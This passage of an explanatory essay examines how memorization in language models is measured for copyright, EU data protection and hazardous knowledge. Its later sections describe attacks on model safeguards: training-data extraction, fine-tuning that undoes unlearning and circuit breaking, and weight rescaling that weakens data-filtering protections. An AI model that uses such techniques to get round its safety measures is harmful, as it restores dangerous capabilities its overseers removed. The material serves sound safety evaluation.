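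His general rule is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's remark that training falls outside the exception if memorization is unavoidable. The two courts could still agree on the narrower position that the exception covers training but not a recognizable work that remains in the weights afterward. Developers would then need to know which works their models had memorized.

The part of the opinion that decides the case concerns Gemini's answers, which can draw on articles that the chatbot has just fetched from the web. Szpunar would have courts consider two factors:

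- whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall
- whether the answer only reports the article's facts, or reuses its form of expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the original

Near-verbatim matching can help identify recognizable expression, but it can't show whether readers still need the article, just as it can't show market harm in American fair use cases.

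Szpunar adds that a chatbot generally infringes the separate right of making an article available when the article's expression is *systematically* recognizable in answers to questions about it. A researcher could test for this by asking the chatbot many realistic questions about the article and counting the answers that reuse the article's wording. The resulting rate would be useful because it covers only questions about the article, unlike the rate from OpenAI's sample of 20 million conversations.

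### When a likely output counts as a stored copy

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a transitory period. Lemley and Cooper point out that, read literally, the definition also requires the author's permission, so an infringing copy could never exist. Courts have ignored this problem, but it means the wording alone can't decide a new case.

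Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of any work it has memorized, because people can reproduce the work from the weights. They compare such a model to a "probabilistic jukebox", which still contains a song even if it plays it only occasionally. But the chance of generating a near-exact copy must be too high for coincidence to explain, not just above zero. The U.S. Copyright Office has also said that works contained in a model's weights are fixed copies, although Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case for this.

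Lemley and Cooper expect courts to ask how easily someone can extract the work from the model. They are confident about the easiest and hardest cases. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short prompt, with the same result each time, so a court would probably find that the model contains a copy. The model would not reproduce *Sandman Slim*, so it apparently contains no copy of that book in any meaningful legal sense.

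The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to a huge tree of possible sentences, in which each new token is a branch. If a prompt produces a protected passage once in 1,000 attempts, nobody would say that the other 999 outputs were already stored in the model, so it seems odd to say it of the one that matches. They make a similar point about *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates planets as players reach them. A court would probably not say that a planet nobody has visited is already fixed in the game.

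Lemley and Cooper also give the best reply to their own argument. Each of the 999 other outputs might have a probability of one in 100 million, while the protected passage has a probability of one in 1,000. On another 1,000 attempts, the passage would probably appear again, and the other outputs would all be different. In the game, no planet is that much more likely to appear than the others. They still think a court would probably find no copy when extraction takes thousands of attempts, but they call their overall conclusion tentative.

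Lemley and Cooper's later paper narrows the conclusion of Cooper and Grimmelmann's. Lemley and Cooper accept that ruling out coincidence is enough to show memorization, but they distinguish information that can generate a work from a copy of the work that persists in the system. Their test would help developers more than Cooper and Grimmelmann's would, but Llama 3.1 70B would still count as a copy of several famous books. Lemley discloses that he has represented the defendants in *Kadrey*, *Bartz* and *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

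Haviv and colleagues argue that extracting a passage from a model doesn't prove that the model contains a copy of it. According to Lemley and Cooper, Haviv and colleagues draw an analogy with brain scans, in which a computer can turn a person's brain signals into a recognizable image of what they saw, although the signals are not a picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain scan needs a separate system to create the image, whereas a language model generates the passage itself. Matched controls also help answer the worry that the prompt supplied the content, because if it did, the same prompts would work on unseen text.

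The legal scholar Oren Bracha, whom Haviv and colleagues cite, raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that copyright protects expression, not the physical encoding of a work inside a machine. No experiment could refute this, because it is a claim about what the law covers. Lemley and Cooper like the argument as policy but doubt that it describes current American law. Courts protect unpublished letters, for example, even though their writers never communicated them to the public, and the statute defines copies the same way for infringement as for protection.

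### What an expert would have to measure

We can see where these views differ by treating Passages A and B as complete short poems. A third poem, Passage D, is also in the training data but left a weaker trace in the model. At each of its 50 positions, the model gives the true token a probability of 0.49 and a wrong token a probability of 0.5.

| View | Decisive measure | Passage A | Passage B | Passage D |
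|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model is a copy of whatever it has memorized | Probability compared with matched controls | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| A model is a copy of what people can easily extract | Near-verbatim extraction within a query budget | Copy | Depends on the procedure | No copy |
| A model is a copy of what simple prompts recognizably bring out (Munich) | Comparison of outputs with the work | Copy | Probably a copy | No proof |
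| Extraction does not show that the model is a copy | None | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Passage D has a generation probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Lemley and Cooper report that text from closely matched books outside the training data scores between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. D is above that range, so by that standard the model has memorized it. But greedy decoding gets every token wrong. Even if we allow five substitutions and assume that a wrong token doesn't affect the later ones, a user would need about 3 billion samples to extract the passage. A court that followed Cooper and Grimmelmann would have to call the model a copy of a poem that nobody could extract from it without already having the text.

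Under the extraction test, the same model could count as a copy of Passage B if the developer publishes the weights but not if the developer keeps them private. Someone who has downloaded the weights can get a near-verbatim copy of the passage on the first attempt with greedy decoding, whereas a chatbot user who can only sample would need about 340 attempts.

Lemley and Cooper do not give a number of attempts that separates easy from difficult extraction. They suggest that users won't make 1,000 attempts to get a work they can find elsewhere, but they note that a single run of beam search can often find a passage with a probability of one in 1,000. An expert using their test would therefore have to state the decoding procedure, the differences permitted between the output and the original, the number of attempts allowed, and how much of the original text the prompt contained.

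The answer can also change after the developer releases the model. Lemley and Cooper accept that whether a model contains a copy depends partly on the state of extraction research. A model that passed every test in 2025 could count as a copy in 2027 because someone found a better prompt, even though its weights had not changed. Comparison with matched controls depends less on which prompt a researcher finds, but it can also miss text that only a longer prefix reveals.

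Neither test is practical to run on every work in the training data. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of GPU time to test Llama models on about 0.1% of Books3, which is itself a small part of Llama's training data. Courts will probably have evidence only about works whose owners can afford the tests or works famous enough to attract researchers.

Even if a court found that the weights contain a copy, the expert would still need to show which protected words the model holds, because models often memorize standard copyright notices, which appear in many books and are not creative expression. The developer could still argue that a copy nobody can realistically retrieve is too trivial to matter. American courts have excused copying as trivial when a work was barely visible in the background of a film, but Lemley and Cooper say that no court has yet applied the idea to a model. The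 developer could also plead fair use. Evidence about how easily people can extract the work would matter to both defenses, even if the court had used matched controls to find the copy.

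## Which measure fits the protection of personal data

Copyright owners who sue a developer generally have to prove what a model contains or reproduces, whereas under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the developer has to show that the model will not reveal people's information. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, even if the training was unlawful.

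### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The Board answered no that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It reasoned that weights can retain personal information even though they contain no readable records. A model is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used:

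- that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone obtains the data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and any other information they could get. The attack that made ChatGPT repeat a word until it emitted training data cost about $200, so it would surely count as one of those means.

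The test protects every individual, so a low average extraction rate does not show that a model passes. A model that reproduces almost none of its training data still fails if it readily outputs one private person's phone number. An output filter can reduce extraction through queries, but it does not stop someone who has the weights. The EDPB accepts that regulators may require less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anyone can download.

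The Board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant" and no query budget. It warns that passing a test against known attacks proves resistance only to those attacks. Regulators should also look at how the developer chose and filtered the data, how it trained the model and what it documented. If they can't confirm from this that the measures worked, they can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. Uncertainty about what a model has memorized therefore counts against the developer, whereas in a copyright case it usually counts against the plaintiff.

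### Who might get the data out

In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the same information can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. The European Data Protection Board took this ruling into account in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) by Malta's regulator, the IDPC. The Board adopted the draft in July 2026 and took comments until October 30, so the final version may differ.

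Under this approach, a model on a company's own servers could be anonymous for its customers, but the same weights would not be anonymous for people who download them after publication. The EDPB lists people whose abilities may matter, including investigative journalists, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. It cautions developers against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try to identify people. It also says that a contractual ban can only supplement technical protection, so license terms that forbid extraction would count for little on their own. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification easier, and it says that anonymous data becomes personal again if the likelihood of identification stops being insignificant. A better attack can therefore change whether a model is anonymous without any change to the weights, just as it can change whether the model is a copy.

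The legal definition of personal data could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. The EU's member states announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, their position keeps the existing definition. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

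### Three harms and their measures

A model can harm someone's privacy in three ways, and each needs its own evidence.

| Harm | Example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| The person's details come out | A chatbot gives out a private phone number | Extraction and ranking against alternatives |
| The person's presence in a sensitive dataset comes out | A test shows that a clinic trained its model on Alex's record | Membership inference |
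| Someone uses the model to guess a fact about the person | The model infers Alex's income from a job title and postcode | Neither, because the model need not have memorized anything |

Finding out that someone is in a dataset matters only when the dataset is revealing. In the EDPB's example, someone works out from supposedly anonymous data that Alex is a member of a rowing club. The same inference would reveal a diagnosis if the data came from an HIV clinic, but little more than that Alex has appeared online if it came from a general crawl of the web.

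Membership tests also work better on small, specialized datasets than on web-scale ones. Zhang and colleagues' main objection to these tests, that the accuser cannot measure the false-positive rate, is less serious here. A clinic checking its own model can leave a random selection of records out of training and count how many the test wrongly flags. But an attacker needs a text to score, so somebody who knows Alex's name but not what the record contains may have nothing to test.

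Guessing is harder to classify. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that learns from anonymous loan records that people with certain attributes tend to default. If the bank applies this pattern to an applicant who was never in the records, its conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but that does not make the loan records personal data.

The Board suggests testing whether an inference depends on a person's own record by comparing results from two versions of the data, one produced with that record and one without it. If only the version with the record supports the inference, the data relates to that person. Counterfactual memorization applies the same logic to language models, but both tests are impractical for a frontier model. As a fallback, the Board suggests showing that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

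A developer could use matched controls to distinguish memorization from guessing. Suppose a model gives the right nationality for 60% of people in its training data and 58% of comparable people who are not in it. Nearly all the correct answers are probably guesses. If it gives the right phone number for 3% of the people in the data and none of the others, it has memorized some phone numbers. These tests don't address the harm from accurate guesses, because a model that can infer a person's income would still do so if the developer deleted that person's record and retrained it.

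### Why 50 tokens is the wrong length for a phone number

The usual extraction test, which requires an exact match of 50 tokens, can miss a leaked phone number. Suppose a page contains a ten-digit number that takes up four tokens. The model gives each of those four tokens a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 46 tokens in the suffix a probability of 0.3, as in Passage C. The 50-token suffix then has a generation probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, so no extraction test would produce it. But anyone who prompts the model with the words just before the number will get the number about 66% of the time.

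Allowing five edits causes the opposite error. A model could reproduce the 46 ordinary tokens, get the whole phone number wrong, and still count as having extracted the passage.

Researchers chose a length of 50 tokens to rule out lucky guesses, but digits are much harder to guess than words. A random ten-digit number has 10 billion possible values, so it is about as hard to guess as 19 tokens of prose like Passage C. But some of the digits may be public. If a tester already knows the first six, only 10,000 endings are possible, and 1,000 different guesses have a 10% chance of including the right one.

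A better test ranks the true number against the alternatives:

1. Write a prompt using only what an outsider could know, such as the person's name and employer.
2. Compute the probability the model gives to the true number and to every other number that fits the known digits.
3. Find the rank of the true number.

If the true number ranks first among 10,000, the p-value is 1 in 10,000. The exposure score uses the same ranking. This p-value is valid only if the number is ordinary, since a model may favor an ending such as 1234 without having seen the number.

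The tester also needs to know how likely the number is to come out. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone uses a staff dataset to infer salaries and gets one employee's salary right but cannot tell whose. The Board considers the inference ineffective because the person hasn't learned anything reliable about anyone. Similarly, a chatbot user who collects 1,000 different phone numbers, one of them correct, has learned very little. Someone with the weights can do better by searching for the most probable number. If it is 15 times as likely as the runner-up, as the planted number was in *The Secret Sharer*, they can be fairly confident in it.

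Planted secrets avoid the problem of patterns in real numbers. A developer can plant some random numbers once and others many times, then estimate how the rate of leaks depends on how often a number appears in the training data. The estimate doesn't rule out a leak of any particular person's number, and the developer has to plant the numbers before training.

A membership score for a whole text is a poor measure of how much a model has memorized the personal data in it. Tao and Shokri calculated these scores for texts containing email addresses, phone numbers and passport numbers, and found that a text's score was only weakly related to the scores of its private tokens. In one of the two texts with the highest scores, the average was 0.451 over all tokens but 0.243 over the private ones. Most of what the model had memorized was ordinary wording. Tao and Shokri therefore score each token separately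 by comparing it with every other token in the vocabulary, so an auditor who knows where a phone number appears can check those tokens alone.

Developers can also remove personal data before training. In *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July, the EDPB suggests excluding some kinds of websites and using filters that recognize data by its format. These filters should find most phone numbers and email addresses, but they will miss a sentence saying that a named neighbor has epilepsy.

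### Differential privacy as an upper limit

Attacks can only give a lower bound on what a model leaks, because a better attack might find more. Differential privacy gives an upper bound that holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training procedure. The usual way to achieve it has four steps, which the developer repeats throughout training:

1. Calculate separately how each training example would change the weights.
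2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size.
3. Add up the changes and add random noise to the total.
4. Update the weights.

No single example can then have much influence, and the noise hides most of what influence it has. The guarantee is a comparison between training with an example and training without it. Let M(D) be the model that results from training on dataset D, and let D′ be the same dataset without one example. For any set S of possible models,

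P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The other number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases in which the e^ε limit fails. Now let S be all the models for which some membership test would answer "in". The probability on the left is the test's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

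The table shows the limit for a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit (298%) |

At an ε of 1, even a perfect attacker would miss more than 99.7% of the training examples. At an ε of 8, the guarantee doesn't rule out an attack that finds nearly all of them, although real attacks may find far fewer.

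Attack results can also rule out a differential privacy guarantee of a given strength. Tao and Shokri's attack had a true-positive rate 120 times its false-positive rate. The natural logarithm of 120 is about 4.8, so, ignoring δ and sampling error, the training procedure they attacked had an ε of at least that much.

The same inequality limits extraction of short strings. If a random ten-digit number appears in one training example, an attacker has a one-in-10-billion chance of guessing it without the model and at most about a one-in-1.2-billion chance with the model, at an ε of 2 and the δ in the next example. Differential privacy doesn't prevent good guesses based on general patterns, since the model would learn those patterns without the person's data. The EDPB draws a very similar line in its draft, where an inference counts against the data only if it depends on the person's own record.

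### VaultGemma

Google trained a model with differential privacy from the start and released its weights in 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which has 1 billion parameters and was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as Google's earlier Gemma 2 27B. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, but the GDPR protects people, whose data can appear in many sequences. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats every copy as a separate sequence. If someone's phone number appears in three sequences, their ε values add up to 6, and the highest possible true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives rises from 0.74% to about 40%. The guarantee therefore gives strong protection to a person mentioned on one page but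 almost none to someone mentioned on hundreds.

Sinha and colleagues also ran an extraction test on about a million training samples, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. They found no memorization in VaultGemma, exact or within a 10% edit distance, while every ordinary Gemma model they compared showed some. For the reasons above, a test of this length is weak evidence about phone numbers, so for short strings the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy is better evidence. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques regulators should look for, but it doesn't treat any single technique as proof that a model is anonymous.

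The cost in quality is large. Each figure below is the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 somewhat overstates how much private training reduces usefulness, because VaultGemma has Gemma 2's older design and training recipe.

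VaultGemma also makes more false statements. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the models using FactScore, the share of claims in a model's text that a reference source supports. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics it averaged 39.5%, barely above GPT-2's 39.1%. This could also be a privacy problem, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and a model that memorizes less about people may generate more false claims about them.

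### Why privacy attacks make poor copyright evidence

Privacy researchers look for the worst case, which suits a legal test that protects every individual. Carlini explains that an attacker wants a credit card number or a medical history, not a poem. He and his colleagues therefore looked for personal details and faces, used the prompts most likely to make a model leak them, and reported only the minimum they could prove.

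Lawyers have used counts of memorized examples as if they were average rates. The often-cited 600 examples from GPT-2 came from only 1,800 candidates that the researchers checked by hand. In a later study of image generators, the team chose 350,000 training images that they thought a model might have memorized, generated 500 images for each, and found 109 near-copies. One court filing divided the 109 by all 175 million generated images, which makes copying look like a one-in-1.6-million event. Carlini says that 350,000 is the right number to divide by, which gives about one in 3,200, but that even this rate is no guide to copyright. The team was looking for private images, and might have found many more copies if it had been looking for art.

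Plaintiffs have also misused the research. In a lawsuit over GitHub Copilot, programmers quoted a finding by Carlini's team that larger models memorize more. The court was unpersuaded, partly because the team had not tested the programmers' own code, and Carlini agrees with the court. He adds that most of the text his team extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate from many websites. Extracting it proved that the model could leak its training data, but the text would be of little use to a copyright owner. He advises lawyers to collect their own evidence about the specific dispute.

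## Which measure fits hazardous knowledge

Unlike a phone number, which must be exact, a method can be followed from any accurate explanation. In copyright cases, American courts set methods aside and compare wording. A tester looking for hazardous knowledge has to check for the method instead, however it is worded, because the method is what could cause harm.

A model can recite a dangerous paper without being able to use it. It might reproduce the methods section word for word and then give useless advice when a reader's first attempt fails. Another model might correctly explain the failure and adapt the method to different equipment without repeating a sentence from any source. An extraction test would flag only the first model, although the second could help an attacker far more. Recitation adds to the danger mainly when the document is hard to find, since anyone can read a published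 paper without a model.

### Multiple-choice tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the best-known test of hazardous knowledge. It covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026). The questions ask about harmless knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge, on the theory that a model without the harmless knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

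The WMDP researchers checked this theory with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after the researchers tried to remove the knowledge. This result is reasonable support for the theory, but with only 122 questions, chance can move a score by about nine points in either direction.

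Unlike an extraction test, WMDP gives a model credit for knowledge from any source, in any wording. Its main weakness is that a model can often guess the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The paper introduces two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options, measures the perplexity of each answer separately, and compares the results.

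O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then fine-tuned their own models on the rewritten papers. The models' scores often went up. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

Researchers still use WMDP to check whether they have removed knowledge from a model. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) does this with Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023. Tests like this are less useful for comparing the strongest models. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a researcher at the biosecurity group SecureBio reports that models have overtaken human experts on many biology tests and that many of these tests are "pretty much saturated".

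### Open-ended and task-based tests

Harder tests leave less room for guessing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of biology tasks, several of which ask for every correct statement in a list of four to ten. Someone guessing at random would get a whole list right between once in 16 tries and once in 1,024, depending on the list's length. One of the sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical troubleshooting. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models.

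Other test sets give the model a long task that involves writing code or solving a multi-step design problem. These tests show whether a model can apply what it knows, which is much closer to real help than choosing an answer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert at several computer-based tasks, including laboratory automation.

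Task-based tests don't measure what happens away from the computer or whether an untrained person would know what to ask. A low score may also reflect a safeguard rather than ignorance. Zhang and colleagues, for example, scored each refusal on one set as zero. GPT-4.1's refusals similarly hid text that it had memorized.

### How much a model helps people

The most direct measure is uplift, how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. Two trials published in February 2026 measured it for novices using mid-2025 models, and their results seem to conflict.

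Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people on computer-based tasks. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts had already attempted. But models working alone often beat the novices using them, so a more skilled user might have gotten more help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. Of the 77 people who could use language models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is consistent with anything from a 76% fall in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold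 rise. The people with models got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

One explanation for the gap between the trials is that laboratory work requires manual skill that nobody can learn from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found that this explains only part of the gap. They reread the participants' notebooks and chats for one task that began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the right materials, and 12 of them finished the task. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice what the original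 count implies.

Often the models had given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find greater uplift. Uplift trials go out of date quickly, and the laboratory trial's results came out six months after it ended in August 2025.

Developers already base decisions on uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and lists a trial that found 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold uplift for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's own trials contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 with stricter protections. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg quote Anthropic calling that decision "precautionary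 and provisional". A ratio alone would not have settled the decision, because doubling a tiny chance of success is less alarming than doubling a large one.

### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

A developer who finds hazardous knowledge in a model can try to remove it with unlearning methods, which train the finished model further so that it loses one kind of knowledge and keeps the rest. The model's WMDP score may then fall to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. But the score would be the same whether the model had lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

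One way to test whether a model still holds hazardous knowledge is to fine-tune it on text that cannot teach that knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes fine-tuning mainly on small or unrelated datasets for this reason. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material, and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The protection quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia text had not taught the models the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

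According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing protections of this kind within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. It is therefore more useful to ask how much effort it would take to recover the knowledge than whether a model has lost it. That effort includes computing time, suitable training text and expertise.

Recovery effort is similar to a query budget, because extraction and unlearning results are both hard to interpret without knowing what resources the tester was allowed. Both results also depend on the best attack known so far. But sampling doesn't change a model's weights, while fine-tuning adds information to them, so a tester who fine-tunes a model on hazardous text may be teaching it instead of recovering what it knew. The best control is a similar model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model reaches the same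 performance with much less fine-tuning, it probably retained some of the knowledge.

Attackers who query a model must also each run their own queries, whereas one person can fine-tune a downloaded model and publish the result for everyone.

### Removing the data before training

A developer can also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues built a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on topics related to biological threats. They discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens of the remaining data and compared it with a model trained on unfiltered data.

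| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, with the options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

Random guessing scores 25% on all three. When the options were hidden, the filtered model did no better than guessing, and it lost little general knowledge. Its score of 35.4% on the other version may mean that some knowledge remained or that some questions were still guessable.

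To test whether the models could regain hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text didn't bring back any hazardous knowledge.

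Yet the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many attackers could afford. O'Brien and colleagues accept this but argue that the main obstacle is getting suitable text, since WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker who obtains an existing collection does not face that obstacle.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that much of the resistance comes from how the weights happen to be scaled. Part of a language model's calculation multiplies two sets of weights together. Making one set eight times larger and the other eight times smaller leaves the product, and so the model's answers, unchanged. But it changes how fast fine-tuning alters the model. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered model this way, which took no extra training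 or data, and then fine-tuned it on WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps.

| Model | Score on questions used in fine-tuning | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Scores on questions the model didn't train on are more informative, because a model can memorize the answers it trains on. Rescaling reduced the filtered model's disadvantage on those questions from about 15 points to 6. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may offer little or no resistance, which seems too strong given that they did three short runs and a gap remained. But the runs show that resistance to one fine-tuning recipe doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

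Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing single words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

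Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text the 1.8-billion-parameter models needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. The model with the strictest token filtering needed 13 times as much as a model that had unlearned medicine, while the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. Document filtering's advantage over unlearning was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. Medicine may be harder to filter by document because ordinary web pages often mention it, although the two studies also used different unlearning methods and attacks.

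Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic also tried filtering in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained new models from scratch. This reduced the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, so they kept most of it.

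A developer that says it filters harmful content may not be filtering hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. O'Brien and colleagues complain that frontier developers who mention filtering don't say precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

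Researchers increasingly judge these methods by how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) tests whether occasional training against a subject makes it harder for the model to learn that subject later, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much computing power it takes to restore what filtering removed from protein models.

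### Where text-level measures still help

Some filters work from an explicit list. The filter for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. An auditor with the training data can search it for those sequences and for close matches. An auditor without the data could try to extract a listed sequence from the model. Extracting one would prove that the filter had failed, but an unsuccessful attempt would prove little. A membership test is a weaker alternative, and it can miss a paraphrased document that keeps the same content.

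Text-level checks can also estimate how often a filter makes mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues ran their list of terms on documents with known labels. It caught 98% of those about biological threats, but roughly half of everything it flagged was harmless. At that catch rate, a filter would miss 20,000 of a million hazardous documents. The labeled documents were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, so the filter may do worse on forum posts or documents in other languages.

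A developer could check the whole filtering process by planting invented, harmless facts in documents the filter should remove. If the finished model can answer questions about those facts, the filter missed some of the documents. The test borrows the method Wei and colleagues used with invented biographies, and it works even if the model never repeats a planted sentence.

### Knowledge assembled from harmless sources

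Suppose an interview mentions that an anonymous novelist can see the country's tallest lighthouse from her desk. A travel guide names the village where the lighthouse stands, and a local newspaper reports that a writer has bought the village's old post office. None gives the novelist's address, but a reader who has seen all three can work it out. A filter that checks one document at a time would pass them all. Extraction and membership tests would not help either, because no document contains the answer.

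Models can learn from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from English training documents, some of which contained a few words of French. A careful token filter could have removed the French but not the novelist's address, because the training data never stated the address.

Rosati and colleagues make the same point mathematically. If a developer removes a harmful dataset completely, the weights contain no information about it, but the model may still learn the harmful task from safe data. Any measure of the model's memorization of the removed documents would correctly be zero.

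WMDP itself shows some sign of this. It comes with a collection of documents that researchers use as the material to remove from a model. *SHRED* (2026) searched the collection for distinctive words from the correct answers. For 54% of the cybersecurity questions, none appeared. At least one appeared for 93% of the biology questions, but many of the matches in both subjects were coincidences. The test is crude, but it suggests that a model could answer many of the questions without having seen any document in the collection.

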